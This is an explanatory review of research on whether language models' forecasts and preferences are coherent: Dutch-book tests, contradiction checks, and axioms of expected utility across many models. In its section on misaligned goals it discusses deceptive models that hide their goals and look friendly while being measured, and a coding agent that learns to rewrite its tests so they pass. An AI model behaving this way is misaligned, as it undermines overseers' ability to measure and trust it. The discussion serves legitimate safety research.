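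A bettor who can move between sessions buys a ticket from the older model for 60 cents and sells it back for 80, making 20 cents whatever happens. The same trades earn only 10 cents from the newer model. A bettor who knows the fair price can also sell tickets to the older model for an average of 20 cents above that price, compared with 2 cents for the newer one. The newer model is safer in both cases, although its errors are less consistent. The bettor's profit depends on the absolute size of the bias and variance, which the ratio between them doesn't show.

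The measure tests neither probabilistic coherence, as the steady and wavering weather models showed, nor preference coherence. The results therefore don't refute Omohundro's prediction that advanced systems will come to have coherent preferences. Other researchers have tested that prediction more directly.

### What follows for misaligned goals

Hägele and colleagues asked whether advanced AI would fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or in ways more like industrial accidents. As an example of such an accident, they imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. Their results offer some support for expecting such accidents on long tasks, but the critic doubts that mistakes on benchmarks reveal much about goals. When a small model can't follow an optimiser's path, its bias reflects a lack of ability rather than a different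 goal.

The critic asked why anyone should feel reassured by a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which has very high error-incoherence. Sohl-Dickstein thought this would be a much better position, because any goal such a model pursued against its training would probably change across sessions or over time. He also rejected the charge that the paper had ignored deceptive models, which hide their real goals. A deceptive model would reliably cause an outcome its developers didn't want, so its failures would appear as bias.

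That is true only if the deception shows up in the tasks being measured. A model with a hidden goal might answer science questions as well as it could to win trust. Its only mistakes would then be ordinary slips, and if these were random, as they could well be, its error-incoherence would be high. The critic similarly argued that such a model could look incoherent but friendly for as long as researchers were measuring it.

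Sohl-Dickstein also defends the view more broadly, arguing that measured trends have often held from tiny models up to very capable ones and that he trusts them more than thought experiments. That is a good reason to trust predictions about how models will fail at similar tasks, but it gives less support to predictions about goals, which the experiments didn't measure.

The paper identifies a case in which he would expect errors to become more systematic. Its benchmarks rewarded the right thing, but developers may train a model on a faulty objective. For example, they might reward a coding agent whenever its tests pass, and the agent might learn to rewrite the tests. As the agent became more capable, it would get better at pursuing the faulty objective and make fewer random mistakes, until most of its remaining error came from reliably doing what its developers had accidentally rewarded.

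## Contradictions and Dutch books in what models say and forecast

Error-incoherence compares answers with the truth one question at a time, so it misses contradictions between answers. Researchers look for these contradictions by asking groups of questions whose answers constrain one another, then testing the answers for logical consistency or probabilistic coherence.

### Contradictory yes-or-no answers

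Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, describe a contradiction within a single response from Llama 2 7B, a small model made by Meta. They gave it the sentences "A young girl rides her bike" and "This little girl is riding her bike", and asked whether the second follows from the first. They told it to answer "entailment" if the second sentence couldn't be false when the first was true. The model wrote that the second sentence couldn't be false, then answered "neutral", meaning that it doesn't follow. Asher and Bhar attribute this to how models represent logical words such as "not", and argue that models that choose words by probability can't avoid every mistake of this kind.

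Models also have trouble with equivalent wordings and reversed statements. A model that can state that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space, but can't name her when asked who was, has a gap in its knowledge. If it names someone else, it contradicts itself. Rewording a question tests consistency more directly because the right answer stays the same, and even the larger Qwen3 models sometimes failed this test.

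In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed using contradictions to test AI systems whose answers people can't grade. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election and "someone else" a 70% chance, at least one figure is wrong, whoever wins. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) notes that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 had failed simple checks like this one.

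### Consistency through hedging

Mohammad and Hasan (2026) show in *Coherence Under Commitment* that a model can pass such a test without reasoning well. For each of 204 logic problems, they asked each model whether the premises imply the conclusion and, separately, whether they imply its negation. They recorded the probability the model gave to the word "yes" each time. Consistent premises can't imply both the conclusion and its negation, so the two probabilities shouldn't total more than 100%.

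A model that leans strongly towards "no" both times can't break this rule. Qwen2.5-3B was the most consistent of the four small models in the main test. Its two "yes" probabilities totalled more than 100% on only 6% of the problems, but their average total was just 12%. Mohammad and Hasan counted a model as committed to a verdict if it gave one "yes" a probability of at least 60% and at least ten points more than the other. Qwen2.5-3B was committed on about 15 of the 204 problems. TinyLlama-1.1B was committed on 79% of them, but its two "yes" probabilities totalled more than 100% on every problem and 170% on average.

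Answering "no" twice is right for 62 of the problems, where the premises leave the conclusion open. But Qwen2.5-3B answered "no" twice on more than 90% of the problems, regardless of the right answer. It got 38% right, close to TinyLlama's 34%. Qwen2.5-1.5B, half its size, contradicted itself more often and got 40% right, so the larger model's extra consistency came mainly from hedging. These models are small and old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. But the flaw in the test is more general, so anyone who reports how seldom a model contradicts itself should also report how often it gives a definite answer.

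### Ten rules for forecasts

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) note in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that an early test of probabilistic coherence, by Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths in 2024, found incoherent judgments but covered only toy problems with two events. Paleka and colleagues tested forecasts of real events against ten rules. The table shows how a forecaster who always answered 50% would do on each rule. "B if A" means the chance of B supposing A happens.

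| Rule for the stated probabilities | Result for "always 50%" |
|---|---|
| A and not-A add up to 100% | Passes |
| Two wordings of A get the same figure | Passes |
| If A implies B, A is no more likely than B | Passes |
| "A and B" is no more likely than A or than B, and no less likely than A plus B minus 100% | Passes |
| "A or B" is at least as likely as A and as B, and no more likely than A plus B | Passes |
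| A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | Passes |
| A equals the average of "A if B" and "A if not B", weighted by the chances of B and not-B | Passes |
| "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | Fails: 50% against 100% |
| A times "B if A" equals "A and B" | Fails: 25% against 50% |
| A times "B if A" times "C if A and B" equals "A, B and C" | Fails: 12.5% against 50% |

Hedging therefore gets a forecaster through seven rules out of ten, including the rule about opposites that most studies use.

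The questions came from prediction markets and news articles, and all were about events in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o wrote the related questions, such as the negation of each one or a combination of two. The researchers asked the forecaster each question separately. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, most of them on 5,000 groups of questions.

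They measured the size of a violation by treating the forecaster's probabilities as opening prices in an automated market. A trader who moves a price from p to q gains ln(q/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. Suppose the forecaster gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%. A trader who moves these prices to about 45% and 55% gains about 0.01 whatever happens. The score for a group of forecasts is the largest gain a trader can guarantee, and the group fails if it scores 0.01 or more.

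This scale is stricter near 0% and 100%. If a forecaster gives an event 89% and its opposite 1%, the total is also ten points off 100%, but the score is about 0.057. The arbitrage profit, as defined earlier, would be five cents per dollar staked in both cases.

Paleka and colleagues then compared coherence with accuracy, which they measured with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. More coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The correlation was weak for some rules but exceeded 0.9 for some of the checks on conditional probabilities, such as "B if A". A forecaster that always says 50% fails two of those checks, which may be partly why they are informative.

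In one experiment, making a model's forecasts more coherent did not make them more accurate. Researchers built a program that asked the model several related questions, treated its forecasts as prices, and adjusted them the way a trader would correct those prices. The adjusted forecasts did better on the rules the program had used, but no better on other rules. A good forecaster may be coherent because it understands the events, in which case making a worse forecaster's numbers coherent wouldn't give it that understanding.

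### Finding the most profitable set of bets

Checking one rule at a time can miss an inconsistency spread over many forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar avoid this by searching for the best possible Dutch book against a whole set of forecasts.

Suppose a model has stated probabilities p₁ to pₙ for n events. For each event i, a bettor chooses a stake bᵢ, which is positive for buying tickets and negative for selling them. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j, and 0 if it doesn't. If outcome j occurs, the bettor gains bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) on event i. The bettor wants the worst outcome to be as good as possible, while staking no more than $1 in total:

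Maximise t, subject to b₁(M₁ⱼ − p₁) + … + bₙ(Mₙⱼ − pₙ) ≥ t for every outcome j, and |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1.

This is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. The best value of t is the arbitrage profit, which also equals the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, as in the rainy weekend example.

In an example from the study, a model forecasts a stock's return on the next trading day in units of the stock's recent standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much the stock usually moves in a day.

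| Event | Model's probability | Bettor's trade | Nearest coherent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 | Buys a third of a ticket | 0.4111 |
| Return between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 | Buys a third of a ticket | 0.3944 |
| Return between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 | Sells a third of a ticket | 0.8056 |

The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to only 0.7833. The bettor pays 26.1 cents for the two purchases and receives 27.2 cents for the sale. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, which leaves a profit of 1.11 cents on stakes of $1. The model gave probabilities for 14 events in all, and no set of bets on them guarantees more.

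The model had seen the stock's returns for the previous 60 days, and its three probabilities equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. It seems to have counted the days in each range and miscounted at least once, since 24 and 23 add up to 47, not 49. If so, this Dutch book exploits a counting error rather than a confused view of the stock.

### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar chose 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each day, giving 100 "stock-days". Each model saw the stock's last 60 daily returns but not its name. The researchers divided the next day's return into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations, and asked for the probability of each of the 14 events that combine one, two or three of these ranges. They asked each question in a separate session, as if different users were asking, and required answers to four decimal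 places. The study, including the variations described below, collected 365,100 answers from 15 models.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, had the lowest average arbitrage profit, at 0.0021, or about a fifth of a cent per dollar staked. Rounding to four decimal places can account for at most 0.00005 of that. The profit was at least a tenth of a cent on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least a cent on six.

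Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average, at 0.1994, almost a hundred times as much. It was only slightly more coherent than a forecaster who answered 50% to all 14 questions. That forecaster would score 0.25, because the four ranges would add up to 200% and each would have to come down by 25 points.

The newest models weren't the most coherent. The 13 models between these extremes included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all released well after GPT-OSS-120B. But every model ran at its provider's default reasoning setting, so the order may partly reflect how much each one reasoned before answering.

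More coherent models were generally more accurate. The rank correlation between arbitrage profit and Brier score was 0.91, where 1 means identical rankings. But the models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, and of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence and only 32 in accuracy.

This contrast arises partly because next-day stock returns are very hard to predict, which leaves little room for one model to be much more accurate than another. Someone who knew nothing about stocks and gave each of the four ranges 25% would be perfectly coherent and would score 0.214 every time, about as well as the least accurate model. Contradictions may also account for more of the difference in accuracy when returns are this hard to predict. Paleka and colleagues showed that an incoherent forecast can be corrected so that its average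 score improves whatever happens. The correlation of 0.91 is therefore weaker evidence of a general link between coherence and skill than it looks.

The ranking also comes from one prompt about one subject. A model can answer these questions largely by counting, which wouldn't help it forecast an election. Andrews and Sarkar note that they haven't shown the ranking would hold under different prompts, and their further experiments give some reason to doubt that it would.

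### What makes a model more or less coherent

Those experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B, which had seemed particularly coherent in early trials. The size of the effects could be quite different in other models.

Coherence fell when the questions had more logical connections. In one experiment, the researchers asked about each of two stocks and then about both together, for example whether both would fall sharply. Including the joint questions raised the average profit by 0.0024, which is more than the baseline profit for one stock. Some increase was to be expected, because extra questions give the bettor more options and can never reduce the profit.

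The researchers therefore also compared sets of eight questions. Each set asked for the probability that stock A's return would fall in each of the four ranges, and for the probabilities of four joint events. In the "linked" sets, the joint events split one of A's ranges by what stock B did, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range. In the "dispersed" sets, the joint events belonged to different ranges, so there was no such total to match. The average profit was 0.001 higher for the linked sets. In a similar comparison that used two days instead of two stocks, the difference was 0.002.

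More distant events were harder too. When the researchers asked about a single day that was two, five or ten years ahead, the average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008.

Giving the model the number of past returns in each range made it more coherent, as one would expect if miscounting was part of the problem. Telling it to count the returns itself and then apply its judgment made it much less coherent, possibly because it made a new judgment in every session and adjusted related forecasts by different amounts. Naming the company reduced coherence a little, and adding a news headline reduced it more.

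**Irrelevant remarks** could increase the profit about tenfold. The researchers added a short note from the person asking for the forecast. Most of the seven notes made the model less coherent, even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a remark that the person's phone battery was at 70%. The effects were largest when the person said they felt optimistic, and when they said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

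The gut feeling could make the model's forecasts incoherent because the same note accompanied every question, including questions about opposite events. If the model moves both an event and its opposite towards 70%, their probabilities will total more than 100%. A person's optimism might be real evidence about a stock, but it should then make good outcomes more likely and bad ones less likely by matching amounts.

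Averaging up to five answers to each question before looking for a Dutch book helped only slightly, because 95% of the answers were identical all five times. GPT-OSS-120B is therefore more like the steady weather model than the wavering one.

In Goldstein's argument about how software turns word probabilities into answers, averaging many answers restored coherence in the example of the race. Here, the model's answers to the same question hardly varied, so averaging them would change little. Most of the incoherence must come from the model reaching incompatible conclusions about related questions, which asking again doesn't change.

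### Questions asked together and apart

Coherence improved by far the most when Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 related events in one message. The incoherence nearly vanished, and what remained was about as much as rounding would cause. Asking about an event and its opposite together also helped, but pairing less closely related events made the model less coherent.

Filbry and colleagues found much the same with political, economic and social events. They tested three rules: an event and its opposite must total 100%, a broader event must be at least as likely as a narrower one that it includes, and two wordings of the same event must get the same figure. They wrote ten sets of questions for each rule. In separate sessions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave these answers:

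- It gave a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan before September 2026 a 35% chance, and no blockade or quarantine 88%.
- It gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance of controlling at least 75% of it.
- It gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, and a 10% chance that the death toll would "reach four figures".

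A bookmaker could sell the model both Taiwan tickets for $1.23 and pay back $1. On the Donbas, the bookmaker would sell the model the "at least 75%" ticket for 80 cents and buy the "at least 70%" ticket from it for 60 cents. The second ticket wins whenever the first does, so the bookmaker is sure to keep at least 20 cents.

In separate sessions, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5 32B broke most of the rules in more than half of the sets. When the researchers instead asked each set of questions in a single conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers, Gemini's failure rate fell to 10% and Gemma failed one of 30 sets.

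The rates for separate sessions need careful interpretation because Filbry and colleagues counted any discrepancy as a failure. A pair of answers that totalled 101% would count as much as one that totalled 123%. Some of their "equivalent" wordings also differ in meaning. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, and a share price can dip below $100 during the day without closing there. A careful forecaster might reasonably give the two wordings in such a pair slightly different probabilities. But neither problem accounts for the answers about Taiwan or the Donbas.

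If losses make AI coherent, models should be more coherent within a conversation than between conversations. These results fit that prediction, but they don't favour that view over a simpler explanation. A model that can see "35%" earlier in the conversation needs only subtraction to answer the opposite question, whatever its training penalised. The models evidently can apply the rules of probability, and they break them mostly when the answers come from separate conversations.

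### Success, failure and new evidence

Fairly recent models still break the simplest rule, that the chances of opposite outcomes add up to 100%, when they are asked about each outcome separately. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models to estimate the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure in 60 everyday situations, such as a student taking an exam or a company starting a project. No model's two estimates added up to 100% on average. The table gives the average totals for the four companies with both smaller and larger models in the test.

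| Company | Smaller model | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4-mini: 113% | GPT-5.4: 110% |
| Google | Gemini Flash 3: 105% | Gemini Pro 3.1: 104% |
| Mistral | Mistral Small: 110% | Mistral Large: 112% |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 106% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 92%; Claude Opus 4.6: 95% |

Zhipu's GLM-4.7-flash had the highest average, 117%. A bookmaker who sold that model tickets on both success and failure would make about eight cents per dollar staked, on average. Larger models from OpenAI and Google were slightly closer to 100% than smaller ones, but Mistral's was further away, and Anthropic's Sonnet missed by more than Haiku in the opposite direction. Size alone therefore doesn't solve the problem. Comparisons of models before and after their later training suggest that this training matters a good deal.

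When a model's probabilities for success and failure don't add up to 100%, the total is better evidence of incoherence than of optimism or pessimism. Cho and Koshiyama interpret a total above 100% as optimism and a total below 100% as pessimism, but the total would be the same if the two probabilities were swapped. GPT-5.4-mini counts as optimistic by this measure, even though on average it rated both success and failure as more likely than not.

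When the description stated the relevant probability, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, the models repeated it, and the pairs added up correctly. As with the stock forecasts, the inconsistency appeared when each session had to come up with its own probability.

Five of the models took two further tests. In the first, they rated "A and B" as more likely than A alone in 0% to 10% of cases. In the second, the evidence for an outcome grew stronger in four steps. The probability should have moved steadily in one direction, but it went the wrong way in 27% to 47% of cases. A model that gave these answers could still be coherent, because the laws of probability don't determine which facts count in favour of an outcome, and the model could treat one of the steps as evidence against it.

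Filbry and colleagues tested changes of belief more strictly, by comparing models with their own earlier answers. In a guessing game, a model tried to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. It also estimated how likely each answer would be for each animal it was considering. The researchers used Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, to turn those estimates into a probability for each animal. They then compared the results with the probabilities the model gave when it judged the whole series of answers.

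Without reasoning mode, the two sets of figures drifted far apart after a few questions. All three models that had the mode became much more consistent when using it, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

Another of their tasks had an exact solution, because the prompt supplied all the necessary probabilities. In one case, the correct probability for a particular protein, given the evidence, was 96.7%. Gemma answered 64.3% with reasoning mode off and 96.7% with it on. In its written reasoning, Gemma applied Bayes' rule step by step, then kept rechecking the arithmetic long after it had the right answer.

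## Whether models' preferences are consistent, and more so in larger models

A model whose forecasts contradict one another might still have consistent preferences. To test this, researchers offer it pairs of options and check whether its choices fit a single ranking or, by a stricter standard, an expected utility function. Two studies that used many of the same options reached different conclusions. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that preferences become more coherent as models grow, and are highly coherent in the largest. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) found a good deal of incoherence even in the most capable models tested, and no steady improvement with size. Both results can be right, because the studies scored the answers in very different ways.

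### From choices to utilities

Earlier experiments, such as those Yiting Chen and co-authors ran on GPT-3.5 in 2023, covered only narrow tasks like dividing a budget. Mazeika and colleagues used descriptions of 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only a single letter as the answer. They usually asked each question ten times, and also swapped the two outcomes and asked again. Since 500 outcomes form nearly 125,000 pairs, they asked about only a selection, favouring pairs the model seemed to value about equally.

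To turn these answers into utilities, the researchers assume that a model's utility for an outcome varies from one answer to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Software looks for the means and variances that best match how often the model chose each option.

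Suppose every variance is 0.5, so the denominator is 1. A model chooses a horse over a kayak 84% of the time, which puts the horse's mean utility 1 above the kayak's. It chooses the kayak over $10 69% of the time, which puts the kayak 0.5 above the $10. The horse is then 1.5 above the $10, so the model should choose the horse over the $10 about 93% of the time. If it usually chooses the $10 instead, its preferences form a cycle, and no utilities can fit all three preferences.

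Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to some of each model's choices and used them to predict the rest. They counted a prediction as correct if it matched the option the model chose more often, so a preference of 51% counted as much as one of 99%. Predictions were more accurate for models that scored higher on the MMLU exam.

### What improved with scale

Cycles became much rarer in larger models, and in the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes produced one. A model that flipped a coin for every answer would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible ways to answer the three comparisons form a cycle. A model that chose decisively but without any ranking would produce cycles just as often, so the larger models can't have reached 1% just by being more decisive. The wide range of outcomes probably helped, though, because very different outcomes,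 such as a kayak and an asteroid strike, are easy to rank consistently.

More capable models also came closer to the stricter standard, that a lottery's utility should equal the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If $100 has a utility of 1 and $0 a utility of −1, a coin flip between them should have a utility of 0. Mazeika and colleagues found that the gap between a lottery's utility and this average shrank as capability rose. They found the same when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should match the average of its utilities for the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. In this second test, the size of the gap had a clear but loose correlation of −0.68 with the model's MMLU score.

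Another test used 20 small scenarios, each with two starting points that could lead to a good or a bad ending, but with different chances. More capable models assigned each starting point a utility closer to what its likely endings would justify. The pattern disappeared when the researchers made the chances unrealistic, for instance by saying that hard work made a promotion less likely.

Finally, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time, compared with 37% for Llama 3.1 8B. That is a good result with many paintings to choose from, but the largest models still often named something else. These answers are only text, so they don't show whether such preferences drive what a model does.

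Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the consistency comes from the training text; it can't come from losses on these questions. They also found that larger models have utilities more similar to one another's, which they attribute to the large overlap in the models' training text.

Their weakest claim treats decisiveness as a sign of completeness, the axiom that an agent can rank any two options. An agent that values two options exactly equally has complete preferences but still looks undecided. A forced choice can't distinguish it from an agent with a preferential gap, which also has to pick one of the options.

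### Answer order and indifference

Many of a model's choices depend on which option comes first. When they had no clear favourite, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", regardless of which outcome had that label. A critic could object that such a model has no preference to measure, and that averaging its answers across the two orders hides this.

Mazeika and colleagues reply that a model forced to choose between two options always answers "A" when it is indifferent between them. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both when it was $1,000. They also found that counting "always A" as a 50–50 split made utilities much better at predicting choices.

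The example shows that GPT-4o's choices respond to the amount of money. But an agent with complete preferences would be indifferent at only one exact sum, which is unlikely to be $3,000. GPT-4o may have a preferential gap covering a range of sums, or it may have a weak preference that its habit of answering "A" overrides. Offering $3,100 would help distinguish these possibilities. The better predictions don't show which explanation is right, since averaging would also improve them if the habit were just a bias.

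Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, provide some support for the reply. They asked 12 models, all without reasoning mode, to choose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and risk. When the two portfolios were identical, nine of the models put on average more than 95% of their probability on one of the two labels. So models do pick a letter when there is nothing to choose between, and high confidence in a choice need not mean a strong preference.

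Averaging can also create a ranking that the model never followed. In this invented example, the model's choices form a cycle in both orders.

| Choice | First order | Second order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B over C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A over C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first order, the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the second, it reverses all three preferences. The averages rank A above B and B above C, without any cycle.

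In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), Wasson, Song and colleagues found something like this in real models. They asked five models which of two wrongs was morally worse. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, all without reasoning mode. Each set of questions compared seven wrongs, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, in all 21 pairs. Each model answered six sets of questions, each asked in two orders, which gave 60 sets of choices in total. The researchers read the models' probabilities for the two answers directly, so they didn't need to repeat questions.

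In 36 of the 60 sets, the favoured answers fitted a single ranking. Only eight sets passed a stricter test that required a probability of at least 90% for every favoured answer, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. Only 13 sets fitted any mixture of complete rankings with the model's probabilities divided among them, as Goldstein had imagined. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the way the choices departed from one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs before the reversal and the second least bad after it.

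When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted a single ranking, and the four rankings were almost the same. But these rankings matched none of the separate sets. The averaging combined the two orders, as Mazeika and colleagues do, but also six sets of different stories, so the study doesn't show how much of the consistency came from combining the orders.

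The result for separate sets is better than it sounds, because seven wrongs form 35 groups of three and a single cycle among them fails the whole set. Choices made by coin flip would pass about once in 400 attempts. If cycles occurred independently, a pass rate of 60% would mean that only about 1.5% of the groups of three were cyclic, close to the figure for Mazeika and colleagues' largest models. Cycles tend to cluster, so the true share is probably higher.

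### Making one option better

Ajayi and colleagues think fitting utilities to a fixed list of choices is too easy. They tested whether a model that prefers one option to another still prefers the first when it is improved. For example, a model that prefers a generator to some other outcome should also prefer an excellent generator to that outcome.

The researchers took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and built a seven-step ladder around each one. The original statement was step 4, with three worse versions below it and three better ones above. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people corrected some of them, and GPT-5.5 checked the order of the steps. The researchers kept 100 ladders. They compared each step with 30 fixed statements, asking every question ten times with the two statements in each order, for about 420,000 answers per model.

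For each ladder and comparison statement, the seven win rates form a curve. A model passes if the curve never goes down. The first row below is a passing example from Ajayi and colleagues, converted into wins out of 20. The second row changes one number.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins out of 20 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 | Passes |
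| Wins out of 20 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 18 | Fails |

Each model produced 3,000 curves. Across 16 model settings, an average of 59.5% passed. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning mode had the highest pass rate, at 80.1%. When asked to choose directly between two steps of the same ladder, models picked the better one 97% of the time, so unclear ladders can't explain most of the failures. A model that prefers step 5 to step 4, and step 4 to some other outcome, should also prefer step 5 to that outcome.

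### How much the strict measure punishes small dips

The failing curve above has one win too few at step 5. Ajayi and colleagues also measured how closely each curve matched the nearest curve that moves in only one direction, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The failing curve scores 0.997. The average over all models was 0.93, so the overall trends were strong even though about two curves in five failed.

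A curve has six upward steps and fails if any of them goes the wrong way. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that only about 8% of steps went the wrong way. Scoring whole curves therefore makes models look considerably less coherent than scoring single steps, just as testing whole rankings makes them look less coherent than testing single groups of three.

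The clearest sign that the test is harsh is the result for GLM-4.5 Base, a Zhipu model trained only to predict text. Its win rates rose significantly in 87% of its curves and its trend fit was 0.96, but only 10.1% of the curves passed. The researchers took its answers from word probabilities instead of written replies. These probabilities rarely tie, so even a tiny dip may have made a curve fail.

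But small dips can't be the whole explanation. Every passing curve matches perfectly, so if the overall average is 0.93, the failing curves must average about 0.83. Many of their dips must be much bigger than one answer in 20. Chance is also a limited explanation for most of the models, because the researchers used a setting that nearly always selects the most likely word. They describe ways to check whether individual dips are bigger than chance would produce, but don't report the results.

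Even a large dip in win rate doesn't always mean a contradiction. A fall from 18 wins to 13 leaves the model's favourite unchanged, so it creates no cycle. And an agent with a preferential gap may pick either option for no particular reason, so its win rate can vary without going against any preference.

The measure is lenient in one respect. A curve passes if the model always chooses the comparison statement, because the win rate is then zero at every step. That choice may be reasonable when the comparison outcome is far better, but we learn little from it about whether the model notices improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning mode had a statistically significant upward trend in only 58% of its curves, so at least 22% of the curves passed without one. A high pass rate can therefore come partly from strong preferences between very different outcomes.

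### Model size and reasoning mode

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 comes in three sizes, of which nano is the smallest. Ajayi and colleagues tested all three with reasoning mode off and on.

| Model | Curves that pass, reasoning off | Curves that pass, reasoning on | Better step chosen directly, reasoning off | Better step chosen directly, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 95.8% | 98.5% |
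| GPT-5.4-mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 99.0% | 99.4% |

The middle-sized model passed most often in both modes. Outside this family, two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, did about as well without reasoning mode as GPT-5.4 did with it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't come from scale. They suggest that small models may gain coherence from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, but they didn't test this.

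The last two columns, however, show that the larger models did better in both modes when they chose directly between two steps. This test of single pairs is closer to what Mazeika and colleagues measured, and its result agrees with theirs. The improvement is small because even nano scores 95.8%.

The range of models also matters. Mazeika and colleagues tested models ranging from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to a Llama model with 405 billion, including several from 2023. Some of the smallest may barely have understood the questions. Ajayi and colleagues mostly tested models from 2025 and 2026, when even a small model could follow the task. Both results would make sense if scale first removes confusion and then adds little consistency. As with error-incoherence, whether larger models look more coherent depends on the measure and on how hard the questions are.

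Reasoning mode had a more consistent effect within GPT-5.4. It raised the pass rate by 32.9 percentage points in nano, 20.2 in mini and 17.3 in the full model. Nano with reasoning beat the full model without it. Results were mixed in other models. Reasoning raised the pass rate by 4.1 points in Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.1 in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, but lowered it by 8.8 in another version of GLM-4.5.

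Some of the gain in GPT-5.4 may come from flatter curves. In all three sizes, reasoning mode reduced the share of curves with a significant upward trend, from 77% to 66% in the full model. But the trend fit also improved, and the models chose the better step more often when comparing steps directly, so reasoning probably did make their preferences more consistent, though by less than the pass rates suggest.

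The gains also varied by subject. With reasoning mode on, models passed 89% of the curves about life and species, but only 39% of those about personal freedom and 43% of those about religion. Ajayi and colleagues think models may be reproducing disagreements in their training text. That would fit Mazeika and colleagues' guess about where the preferences come from, but these percentages come from only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion.

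### Testing the axioms separately

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, also found that reasoning mode makes models' preferences more consistent. They wrote a test for each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and ran the tests on several families of fairly small models, including Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3.

To test completeness, they swapped the order of two options, such as $100 today and $105 tomorrow, and checked whether the model made the same choice. For transitivity, they looked for cycles in its preferences among three options. For continuity, they offered $20 for certain or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of the $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. The model should switch to the gamble once and never switch back. For independence, they mixed two options with the same third option and checked whether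 the model's preference stayed the same.

Models with reasoning mode broke the axioms less often. But in the tests of continuity and independence, the researchers told the models to maximise their monetary gain, so a model could pass by calculating averages correctly, whatever it would have preferred without the instruction. The tests of completeness and transitivity didn't always specify a goal, so they are better evidence of the models' own preferences.

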